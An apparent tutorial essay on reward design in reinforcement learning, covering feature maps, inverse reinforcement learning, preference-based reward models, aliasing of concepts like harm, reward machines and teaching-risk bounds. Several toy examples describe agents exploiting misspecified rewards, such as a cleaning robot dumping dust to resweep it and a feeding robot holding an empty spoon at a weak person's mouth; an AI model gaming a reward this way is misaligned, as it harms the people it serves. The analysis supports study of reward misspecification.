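# When the designer's concepts are not in the agent's state: harm, wellbeing and other missing features in reward design

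## What does a reward function have to work with?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent tries out actions, a formula called the reward function converts the results into numbers, and training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever made the numbers larger. Researchers have trained simulated robots and Atari players this way, and AI developers use a variant to tune language models' answers.

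Designers often want a robot to help without doing harm, or an app to leave its users better off. But a reward function can only compute its score from the quantities it receives, and these seldom include harm or wellbeing. Abbeel and Ng (2004) suggest in a footnote to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a driver's true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", which is hard to write as a function of the states in a driving problem. Happiness, harm and wellbeing are examples of a target concept, written c, which is what the designer wants the reward to depend on.

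### The Markov decision process

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abbeel and Ng write it as (S, A, T, γ, D, R). S is the set of states, each describing the whole situation at one moment, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state. The process is called Markov because this probability depends only on the present state and action. D gives the probabilities of the starting states. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

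A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. It maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Running a policy produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of that run is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Chance affects both the starting state and the transitions, so training aims to maximise the expected return, also called the value of the policy. This setup rests on a conjecture called the "reward hypothesis", which Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* as the field's backdrop assumption. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

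A full state holds far more detail than anyone wants to score, so designers summarise it. A state feature is a number computed from the state, and the feature map φ turns a state into its list of features. The simplest reward gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

In Abbeel and Ng's driving problem, one feature records whether the car has just hit another car, and a second records whether it is in the middle lane. The weights set the trade-off between them.

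Suppose a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. Its reward function has eight features, which are the spoon's distance from the mouth in metres and the arm's seven joint angles. The designer puts a weight of −1 on the distance and 0 on the angles. The reward is linear in these features, but distance is a nonlinear function of the spoon's coordinates, so no weighting of the raw coordinates would reproduce it. Converting the coordinates into a distance is therefore part of the reward design, and it happens before anyone picks a weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a spoon that starts 0.3 metres away and moves 0.1 metres closer at each step receives a total discounted reward of −(0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.1) = −0.561. An arm moving at half the speed receives −0.891, so training favours the faster one. If the food slides off at the first step, the fast run still receives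 −0.561, because none of the eight features depends on the food.

Changing the weights would not help. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted sums of each feature under that policy, μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every choice of weights, even if only one of them feeds people.

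### Where a reward comes from

The oldest way to get a reward is to write it by hand. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) presents a simulator in which robots practise six care tasks, including feeding. One part of the feeding reward scores progress in moving the spoon closer to the mouth and getting food inside. Another part represents the person's preferences about care by subtracting a weighted sum of costs. The weights are 1.0 for spilling food on the person, 1.0 for food entering the mouth at high speed, 0.25 for fast movement of the robot's hand, 0.05 for forces above 10 newtons near the mouth, and 0.01 for force applied away from the mouth. Because these costs come in different units, we can learn little from the ratio of two weights about which cost matters more to the person. Abbeel and Ng report, from their own work and from conversations with engineers, that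 in practice people adjust such numbers until the behaviour looks right.

Demonstrations can replace the adjusting. Inverse reinforcement learning, described in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts with an expert's behaviour and tries to find the reward that the expert is maximising. Many rewards fit any given behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits every behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

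Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with this ambiguity. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above some small number ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, and for any weight vector of length at most 1,

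|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

where π is the mixture and π_E the expert's policy. The learner does almost as well as the expert whatever the expert's true weights are, and it need not discover them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a recent textbook, still presents the method in this form.

The guarantee holds only if the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has. The expert's behaviour enters the calculation only through μ(π_E), a summary in the designer's own features. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations that suffices grows a little faster than the number of features, so a designer cannot include every feature that might matter and expect the same few demonstrations to be enough.

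People can't demonstrate some tasks, for instance because the robot's body is nothing like a human one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had contractors watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip in each pair. They then trained a neural network to assign rewards that would explain those choices. A network that predicts reward from human judgements is called a reward model, and fitting one to choices between pairs of behaviours is called preference-based reward learning.

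The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r̂(σ) for the sum of the estimated rewards over a clip σ. The probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² is

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp r̂(σ¹) / (exp r̂(σ¹) + exp r̂(σ²))

which depends only on the difference r̂(σ¹) − r̂(σ²). Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the gap between two players standing for the chance that one beats the other. Without discounting, the fast feeding run above scores −0.60 and the slow one −1.05, and the formula predicts that a judge picks the fast run 61% of the time. Multiply every reward by ten and the prediction rises to 99%, so the scale of the fitted reward reflects how consistently people chose. A constant added to every step makes no difference at all between clips of equal length.

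Fitting means adjusting r̂ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Their experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. Developers now use the same formula with language models. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they usually take a language model, add a small component that turns its final internal state into one score, and train the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one.

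### Three inputs that are easy to confuse

Someone has to choose the inputs to any reward function, and this choice is separate from choosing the inputs to the policy. Abel and colleagues describe the situation using Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent she can influence only through a reward function. Alice may understand every detail of the environment, while Bob has limited perception and a limited set of functions for modelling it. Her idea of the task, the input to the reward she writes, and the input to Bob's policy can all differ.

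In the feeding simulation, the policy's inputs, the reward's inputs and the concept the designers had in mind are all different. The robot's policy receives the position and orientation of the spoon hand, the arm's joint positions, the forces on the hand and the pose of the person's head. Erickson and colleagues chose these inputs because a real robot could obtain them. None of them records the food. The reward is computed from the simulator's state, so it can penalise a spill directly. The designers had in mind the person's experience of the care. Their diagram goes from the person's physical state, such as the force on the body, to an approximate mental state, and then to the preference reward. The cost terms themselves measure forces, speeds, pressure and spilled food.

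Robotics researchers have a name for data that exist during training and disappear afterwards. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines privileged information as variables that a simulator exposes and a physical robot cannot measure directly, such as exact contact forces, the pose of an object or the shape of the terrain. The split shows up in the objective that *Echo* (2026), a paper on training robots to act from camera images, sets for its policy:

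J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, π_θ(o_t)) ]

The policy π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, receives only the observation o_t, while the reward R receives the privileged state s_t.

A policy can succeed without observing every feature that matters to its task. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, report that a policy trained on the simulator's true reward succeeded in 99% of feeding runs without observing the food, presumably because steady movements keep food on a spoon whether or not the robot can sense it. A policy also doesn't normally need its reward after training. In the framework of *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), both the privileged information and the rewards are absent by then. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes an exception, in which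 agents that keep running totals of several kinds of reward as part of their state have a problem when the rewards stop.

A concept can be missing from the policy's input and still shape the policy, provided that the reward function can compute it during training. When the concept is missing from the reward function's input, privileged information from a simulator helps only if the programmers included the variables needed to compute it. Outside simulation, there is no full state to read from. A robot learning to scramble eggs in a real kitchen needs a reward that is a function of its sensors, as Christiano and colleagues note.

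### Human and robot representations

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives this mismatch a notation. Neither the person nor the robot has access to the full state s. The person receives observations o_H through eyes and ears, and the robot receives o_R through its sensors. Each then condenses a history of observations into a representation of what matters for the task, φ_H(o_H) for the person and φ_R(o_R) for the robot. The robot's representation could be, for example, a hand-written list of state features, raw sensor data, or the internal activations of a neural network.

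The person judges behaviour with a reward r_H that takes φ_H(o_H) as input, while the robot learns a reward r_θ that takes φ_R(o_R) as input. Every demonstration or comparison from the person therefore reflects φ_H, but the learning algorithm treats it as if it reflected φ_R. For example, a person might reject a clip because the food fell, which φ_H captures. If φ_R consists of a distance and seven joint angles, the algorithm has to fit the rejection using those.

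Bobu and colleagues call the human representation recoverable if there is a function f with f(φ_R(o_R)) ≈ φ_H(o_H) in every state. To compare representations they use a stricter measure:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(Φ_R)

The sum runs over sequences of states. F, the translation from robot to human terms, is restricted to a matrix, and so to linear functions, on the grounds that a complicated translation would take too many human labels to learn. The last term, with a weight λ set by the designer, penalises long representations because irrelevant entries make spurious correlations more likely. The two terms trade off because raw sensor data keep everything the sensors recorded but are so large that learning from them reliably takes an impractical amount of human data, while a short list of features is easy to learn from but probably leaves something out.

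Information about c can be lost at two points in this chain. If the robot has no camera or scale, o_R may contain no trace of the food, and no choice of φ_R can recover it. If a camera records the food but φ_R discards it, a better feature map is enough. In both cases the reward function receives no information about the food, so its input doesn't show which repair is needed.

The human's features φ_H can also contain errors, because they are built from partial observations. Bobu and colleagues treat r_H as the person's approximation to a true preference r* over states. For example, a carer who watches the spoon arrive may not notice that the food is too hot, and a robot that recovered the carer's φ_H perfectly would miss this too. This matters for concepts like harm, because the people judging it may not see all of it.

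A designer can fix the feeding robot's problem by adding a count of spilled food, but there is no similarly obvious count for harm or a user's wellbeing. Suppose c matters to the people a system serves and no function of φ_R recovers it. How far wrong does the system go when it optimises the best substitute its features allow? If the designer adds a feature trained on human judgements, does that close the gap, or does the error move into the model that computes the feature?

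## When can a concept not be written in the agent's features?

A target concept c is expressible in a feature map φ if there is a function g such that c(s) = g(φ(s)) for every state s. This holds exactly when any two states with the same features also have the same value of c, so we can test it by comparing states rather than by trying out infinitely many functions.

If c(s) = g(φ(s)) everywhere and φ(s) = φ(s′), then c(s) = g(φ(s)) = g(φ(s′)) = c(s′).

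Conversely, suppose c has the same value in all states with the same features. Let g(x) be the value of c in the states whose features are x. Then g(φ(s)) = c(s) for every s.

Aliasing means that two states have identical features but different values of c. A single aliased pair makes c impossible to write in terms of the features. The word comes from an older problem in robotics. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) uses "perceptual aliasing" for cases where an agent cannot always pick the right action from what it perceives. There the policy's input lacks the necessary information, whereas here the reward function's input lacks it.

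### The spoon with four states

A simplified version of the feeding robot has four states. The spoon is either near the mouth or far from it, and either has food on it or is empty. The designer wants food to reach the mouth, so c is 1 when the spoon is near with food and 0 otherwise. The reward function receives one feature, which is 1 when the spoon is near and 0 when it is far.

| State | Feature φ | Target concept c |
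|---|---|---|
| Near, with food | 1 | 1 |
| Near, empty | 1 | 0 |
| Far, with food | 0 | 0 |
| Far, empty | 0 | 0 |

The two far states have the same feature, but this does no damage because c is 0 in both. The two near states also have the same feature, and c differs between them, so c is inexpressible. Any reward function has to give both near states the same number x. If x is between 0 and 1, it is off by 1 − x in one state and by x in the other, and one of these errors must be at least 0.5. The same holds for any aliased pair s and s′, by the triangle inequality:

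|c(s) − g(φ(s))| + |c(s′) − g(φ(s′))| ≥ |c(s) − c(s′)|

For any g, at least one of the two errors is at least half the gap in c. A larger neural network would not help, because it would still receive the same input in both states. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether the reward model is a weighted sum or a neural network.

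One natural choice for x is an average. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats a feature map as a function that merges states into abstract states, and sets the reward of an abstract state to a weighted sum of the rewards of the states inside it. If the spoon has food on it in 80% of the near states in the data, the average is 0.8. But this figure depends on how the robot behaved during data collection. If the robot later learns to hurry and drops the food every time, it still receives 0.8 for each arrival.

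Suppose the designer now adds a second feature, which is 1 when there is food on the spoon. Each state then has a different pair of feature values, so c can be written as a function of the features, namely their product. But no weighted sum of them equals c. Because c is 0 in the near, empty state, the weight on nearness must be 0. Because c is also 0 in the far state with food, the weight on food must be 0. Yet c is 1 in the near state with food, so the two weights must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0. The designer must either supply the product as a third feature or use a nonlinear reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot should query people when their feedback leaves some features unclear, still assumes a weighted sum of features that a designer wrote, a model learned or a language model proposed. When such a reward fits badly, the features may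 lack information, or they may only need to be combined differently.

The test also depends on which states we include. If food never fell off the spoon, the state where the spoon is near but empty would never occur, and nearness alone would be enough. *Bad Habits* (2023) warns of a similar problem in the representations that policies use: grouping states that are alike under one policy may generalise badly to states that policy doesn't usually visit. A designer who tests the feature map on careful demonstrations may find no aliased states and then train a policy that visits many of them.

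Expressibility is close to recoverability as Bobu and colleagues define it, but recoverability is stricter because it covers everything the person attends to. A robot might be unable to recover the flavour of the food, which the carer noticed, but still be able to compute whether any food arrived.

### Five causes and their cures

The easiest case to repair is one where the raw input contains the information but the chosen features omit it, as when φ ignores food that the camera shows. Bobu and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose reward is the amount of dust it collects. Its best policy is to dump the dust out and sweep it up again, because the representation leaves out whether the robot adds dust to the floor and whether it has covered the whole house. The designer can fix this kind of problem by adding features. In one version of the method in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning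 by Learning Features*, a person who corrects a robot mid-task can teach it a missing feature, which the robot adds to its set before updating the reward.

Someone first has to notice that a feature is missing. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* describes two early algorithms that detected perceptual aliasing by monitoring the corrections an agent makes to its estimates of long-term reward. One then avoided the ambiguous states, and the other built a short-term memory to tell them apart. This detection is much less useful when the reward itself is aliased. The spoon robot receives the same reward in both near states, so the evidence that they differ has to come from a person who can see the food.

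Some concepts depend on history. Suppose the person asks the robot to stop and then says nothing more. Five minutes later, the spoon, the arm and the person's posture may be exactly as they would have been without the request, but another spoonful is now unwelcome. The solution is to give the reward function a memory, and researchers often use a reward machine for this. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. It changes state when certain events happen, and the reward depends on its current state. The feeding robot needs only two machine states, "no request yet" and "asked to stop". The spoon state "near with food" earns 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Pairing the four spoon states with the two machine states gives eight combined states, and the reward is an ordinary function of these.

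*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as keeping enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, so that standard training algorithms work. In its mining example, the final reward is 1 if the agent collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum. An ordinary reward machine can only output fixed numbers, so the paper introduces a stochastic version for noisy rewards. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) trains directly on the combined states, whereas earlier work typically computed separate value estimates for each machine state.

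A reward machine still depends on events that the agent can detect. If the robot has no microphone, its machine stays in the state "no request yet". Remembering everything is impractical because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying rewards without memory. So the designer has to choose what the machine remembers, and can leave something out here too.

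If no sensor records the concept, changing φ can't help. For example, a robot without a thermometer can't measure whether the food it serves is hot enough to burn. The best solution is to install a thermometer. Otherwise the robot can only estimate the temperature from related signs, such as steam or the time since someone heated the bowl. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean value of c among the situations that produce the same observations. Two bowls that look the same get the same estimate, so it can be right on average and wrong about a particular bowl. Longer records may narrow the range of possible temperatures, since a robot that watched the bowl come out of the microwave knows more than one that has just arrived. The same problem arises for pain or nausea that a person doesn't show.

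A concept may also depend on what would have happened otherwise, as harm does on many accounts. Suppose a person coughs just after a robot feeds them a spoonful. Whether the robot made things worse depends on whether they would have coughed anyway, and a log of the meal only contains what did happen. Better cameras and longer memories improve the log, but the designer also has to choose an alternative to compare with and model what would have happened in it.

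Finally, the concept may be vague or contested. The expressibility test assumes that c(s) is a definite number, but two carers may disagree about whether a quick, tidy meal was better for someone than a slow one with conversation, and researchers disagree about what wellbeing consists of. In such cases there is no single function to recover from the features, and adding sensors will not settle the disagreement. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, mention Ruth Chang's argument against assuming that people can compare any two experiences. A numerical reward cannot represent incomparable outcomes, because it always ranks one above the other or makes them equal. The designer can pick a definition and defend it, or keep several versions of c and check where they lead to different behaviour, but neither option discovers a "true" c.

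Several of these causes can apply at once. To judge whether hot food harmed someone, a robot may need a thermometer, a memory of what it served and an estimate of what the person would have eaten instead. If it lacks all three, adding only one will not let it express the concept.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Giving the reward function the full state removes all aliasing between states, but there are still tasks that it cannot express. Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task:

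- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- a partial ordering of policies, which may place some above others and leave some pairs unranked
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions

The rewards are Markov, so they may depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier. The main theorem shows that, for each of the three kinds of task, no Markov reward captures at least one task in some environment.

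The example in their proof has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action exactly once. It is easier to follow with meals. Suppose a robot serves breakfast and then supper, and each can be porridge or soup. The person is happy with either order but doesn't want the same dish twice in a day. The state records which meal it is. Write b_P and b_S for the rewards of porridge and soup at breakfast, and d_P and d_S for their rewards at supper. The four possible days have these returns:

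| Day | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge, then soup | b_P + γd_S | Yes |
| Soup, then porridge | b_S + γd_P | Yes |
| Porridge twice | b_P + γd_P | No |
| Soup twice | b_S + γd_S | No |

The returns of the two acceptable days add up to b_P + b_S + γ(d_P + d_S), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable days. If both acceptable days scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would also be higher, so no choice of the four numbers works.

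Abel and colleagues also give the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why a Markov reward can't express this task. Under such a reward, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then going left in some squares and up in others is optimal too, although the task rules it out.

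Abel and colleagues tested how often no reward can express a task. For each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether some reward could express each set. The share that passed was below 100% in nearly all cases, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are more than contrived corner cases. This seems fair, but people don't choose tasks at random, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a real task would fail. They also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward or correctly report that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. To use them, the designer needs a finite environment and full knowledge of how it works.

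Some finite environments have no inexpressible set of acceptable policies. In an environment with a single state, for example, a reward can make any chosen set of actions optimal by giving 1 for those actions and 0 for the rest. A later summary by Abel and Ho therefore words the theorem too strongly when it implies that every finite environment has such a set. Abel and Ho also restate a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about how they treat delay. One of the four requires the person to be able to compare any two options, an assumption Chang disputes.

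The meals and spoon examples fail for different reasons. In the spoon example, c is a valid Markov reward, and the reward function could compute it if it received the full state. In the meals example, the reward function already receives the full state, and more detail about the present would not help. The return is a sum of separate scores for breakfast and supper, so it has no term for the combination. The designer can solve this by adding memory of breakfast to the state, splitting supper into "supper after porridge" and "supper after soup", and giving a reward of 1 for serving the other dish. Abel and colleagues deliberately exclude this repair by fixing the state space in advance. Their theorem is about what a sum of memoryless scores can represent, and it is not evidence for or against the claim that harm or wellbeing can be computed from a particular set of features.

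Skalse and Abate show that the limits on Markov rewards affect three families of tasks that people plausibly want. Their standard is demanding because the reward must rank all policies in the right order.

For tasks with several objectives, a single Markov reward works only if the combined objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. Suppose one policy for feeding someone scores 10 for comfort and 0 for nutrition, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. A designer who judges each policy by its worst score prefers the third. But the first two average 5 on each objective, so under any positive weights at least one of them has a higher weighted sum than the third.

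A person may prefer a guaranteed payoff of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a new Markov reward that ranks all trajectories as the old one did can only rescale the return and add a constant to it. Neither change makes an agent more cautious. The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. They note that other changes can be possible in an environment where many of those sequences never occur.

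Their third family is modal tasks, which depend on what is possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express such a task, but the designer would have to work out in advance which states allow a return. No single reward works across all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Algorithms already exist for some tasks in each of the three families, so the results limit what a single Markov reward can express, not what reinforcement learning can do.

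### Getting the same behaviour from another reward

Designers mostly care about what the robot does, and different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The best-known case is potential-based shaping, from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With γ = 0.9, and Φ equal to 1 near the mouth and 0 far from it, the robot gains 0.9 for approaching and loses 1 for retreating. Without that loss, the robot could earn bonuses for ever by moving back and forth. Abel and Ho make the same point with a marathon runner who rewards herself only for beating yesterday's time. She would earn the most reward by getting slower and then improving again.

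Skalse and Abate give a more general construction. If the reward function receives the full state, any policy that picks one definite action in each state can be made optimal by setting the reward to 0 for that action and −1 for every other. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves little for the robot to learn. Skalse and Abate use their stricter standard because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so a reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

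The case is harder when the reward function receives only some of the features. The spoon robot can still behave as intended if it always starts with food on the spoon and moves too slowly to spill any. Rewarding nearness to the mouth then produces the same behavior as rewarding c, even though c still cannot be written in the features the reward function receives.

Things are different if the spoon sometimes starts far away and empty. The robot should approach if there is food on the spoon and go back to the bowl if there isn't. If food doesn't affect how the spoon moves, nearness changes in the same way from both far states, so any reward based only on nearness and the robot's actions has the same best actions in both. At most, such a reward can make approaching and refilling equally good.

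The person's reactions can break the tie. In a toy version, suppose they push an empty spoon away after one step but leave a full one where it is, refilling and approaching each take one step, and the food on the spoon never runs out. The reward is 1 for each step near the mouth, and γ is still 0.9. A robot that keeps coming back with an empty spoon is near at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a total of about 4.7. A robot that refills first is near from step 2 onwards, for a total of 8.1, so it learns to refill. But if the person is too weak to push the spoon away, holding the empty spoon at their mouth from step 1 onwards gives 9, so the robot learns to do that instead.

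## How much is lost by optimising a substitute?

A designer who can't write c in the available features has to reward something else. The function that the agent actually optimises is called the substitute reward. One way to choose it is to collect states in which people have measured c, and then pick the function g of the features with the smallest average squared error. This error has two parts:

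E[(c − g(φ))²] = E[Var(c | φ)] + E[(E[c | φ] − g(φ))²]

The second part is zero if g(φ) is the average value of c among the states with features φ, so by this measure the average is the best substitute. The first part comes from differences in c between states with identical features, and no function of the features can reduce it. If the spoon has food on it in 90% of the near states, the best reward for being near is 0.9, and an average squared error of 0.09 remains in those states.

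This average describes the policy that produced the data, and a different policy can make it badly wrong.

### A careful policy and a fast one

In the spoon example, the reward function's only input is how near the spoon is to the mouth. Suppose a run lasts 20 steps without discounting, food falls off only on the way to the mouth, and the true reward is 1 for each step the spoon is near the mouth with food on it. A careful policy arrives after 10 steps and keeps the food 90% of the time, while a fast one arrives after 4 steps and keeps it 20% of the time. The designer fits the substitute reward to data from the careful policy, so it gives 0.9 for each step near the mouth.

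| Policy | Steps at the mouth | Food kept | Substitute return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| Fast | 16 | 20% | 14.4 | 3.2 |

The substitute gives exactly the right value for the policy that produced the data. Training then moves the robot to the fast policy, and the true return falls from 9 to 3.2.

Refitting the reward to new data doesn't help. The average of c under the fast policy is 0.2, and a reward of 0.2 per step gives the fast policy 3.2, which is correct, but gives the careful policy only 2. Any positive reward x per step favours the fast policy, because it gives 16x for fast runs and 10x for careful ones. A negative reward teaches the robot to stay away from the mouth. If hurrying spilled no extra food, the fast policy would be worth 14.4, and optimising the substitute would have found an improvement. The damage depends on how far a new policy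 can shift the average of c among states that look the same.

Checking how well the substitute tracks c in the data may not catch such problems. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant score and comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In the model's original output, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88. But the rare third answer has the highest reward, so a model that maximises the reward always gives it, and average acceptability drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

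### The part of the reward a learner cannot see

We can bound the loss if both the true reward and the available features are linear. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a teacher who demonstrates a task to a learner whose features differ from the teacher's. The true reward is w*·φ(s), where φ now lists everything the reward depends on and w* has length 1. The learner receives only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix the paper calls the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and deletes the others.

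The teaching risk measures how much of the true reward this matrix hides:

ρ(A; w*) = max { w*·v : Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

The learner cannot see movement along any vector v with Av = 0, because it leaves the learner's features unchanged. The teaching risk is the length of the part of w* in those directions. It is 0 if the true reward is a weighted sum of the learner's features, and 1 if the learner sees nothing relevant. Suppose a feeding task has true weights of 2/3 on nearness, 2/3 on food and 1/3 on gentleness. A learner that sees only nearness misses food and gentleness, so its teaching risk is √(4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.75.

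Suppose the learner imitates the teacher well by its own lights, so that its feature expectations, as it sees them, are within ε of the teacher's. Theorem 1 then bounds the difference in true performance:

|w*·μ(π_T) − w*·μ(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π)

Here π_T and π_L are the teacher's and learner's policies, and diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a vector perpendicular to all the hidden directions.

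The proof splits the difference in feature expectations into a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A), because otherwise A would map it to a vector of length at least ε. Since w* has length 1, this part changes the true return by less than ε/σ(A). The hidden part can be as long as diam μ(Π), and it changes the return by at most ρ times its length. If the learner sees every feature directly, ρ is 0, σ(A) is 1, and the bound is ε, which is Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

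A row of five cells shows how bad the hidden part can be. From left to right, the rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, before scaling w* to length 1. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The learner can only see whether it is in the middle cell, which has a reward of 0, so its teaching risk is 1. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step. The worst policy does the same on the left and averages −0.75. Both pass through the middle cell equally often, so a learner that perfectly matches an expert on the features it can see may still follow the worst policy.

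A teacher who knows about the learner's blind spot can limit the damage by demonstrating a less ambitious policy instead of the optimal one. If the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, the only other deterministic policy that matches this demonstration is the one that alternates between the second and third. The learner then averages either 0.25 or −0.25.

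Haug and colleagues tested the bound on 20-by-20 grids divided into 100 square blocks, with one feature per block and random rewards. They gave learners random worldviews of every size from 1 to 100 features and had them imitate an optimal policy. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, consistent with the theorem. But learners often did well even when the risk was fairly large, and the researchers called the bound "overly conservative in general". High risk did less damage when the discount factor was close to 1, because a patient agent only has to know where some reward is, even a distant one, whereas an impatient agent has to find one nearby.

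Another reason for the looseness appears if the learner in the five-cell row sees the number of its cell, from 1 to 5. The true reward is half that number, minus 1.5. Subtracting this constant changes every policy's return by the same amount, so a learner that matches the expert's expected cell numbers also matches the expert's true return. Yet the teaching risk is about 0.90, because the constant counts as hidden in the formula.

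### Choosing which feature to add

The teacher can also reduce the loss by giving the learner new features, for instance by installing a sensor. A teacher who could add any feature would add the true reward, so Haug and colleagues allow only a fixed list of teachable features. In each round of their algorithm, TRGREEDY, the teacher adds the feature that most reduces the teaching risk, and the learner then trains again to imitate the demonstrations. In the feeding task above, adding the food feature lowers the risk from 0.75 to 0.33, while adding gentleness lowers it only to 0.67, so TRGREEDY adds food first.

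In 100 random grids with 70 teachable features each, TRGREEDY did clearly better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner with every candidate feature and keeps the one with the best result, but that method is much slower and requires knowing how the learner learns. In smaller grids with a few large rewards and some obstacles, TRGREEDY usually started with one of those cells.

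All of this assumes the teacher knows w* and A. A hospital engineer may know that a feeding robot lacks a thermometer and roughly how much burns matter. But few designers could write wellbeing as a weighted sum of known features, and doing so would already solve most of the problem.

Proposition 1 of the same paper makes the stronger claim that whenever the teaching risk is above 0, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner could write in its features. The proof assumes that the set of all possible feature expectations, μ(Π), has a smooth boundary, like a ball's. An optimal policy sits at a point on this boundary where w* is perpendicular to the surface. A smooth surface has only one perpendicular direction at each point, so the policy is suboptimal under any reward that points in a different direction.

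In a finite decision process, however, μ(Π) is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and many reward directions can favour the same corner. Suppose a robot can settle in one of three states: far with an empty spoon, far with a full one, or near with a full one. The true weights are 0.8 on nearness and 0.6 on food. A learner that sees only nearness has a teaching risk of 0.6, but rewarding nearness still makes the best state, near with a full spoon, the unique optimum. So a positive teaching risk doesn't prove that the best available reward leads to bad behaviour. The proposition also has to exclude a reward of zero everywhere, because that makes every policy optimal.

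The other results don't need the smooth boundary. Theorem 2 shows that, when the teaching risk is below 1, some reward in the learner's features makes a truly optimal policy nearly optimal, with a shortfall of at most

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A scales any vector. The shortfall goes to 0 as the teaching risk does.

### When improving one thing uses up another

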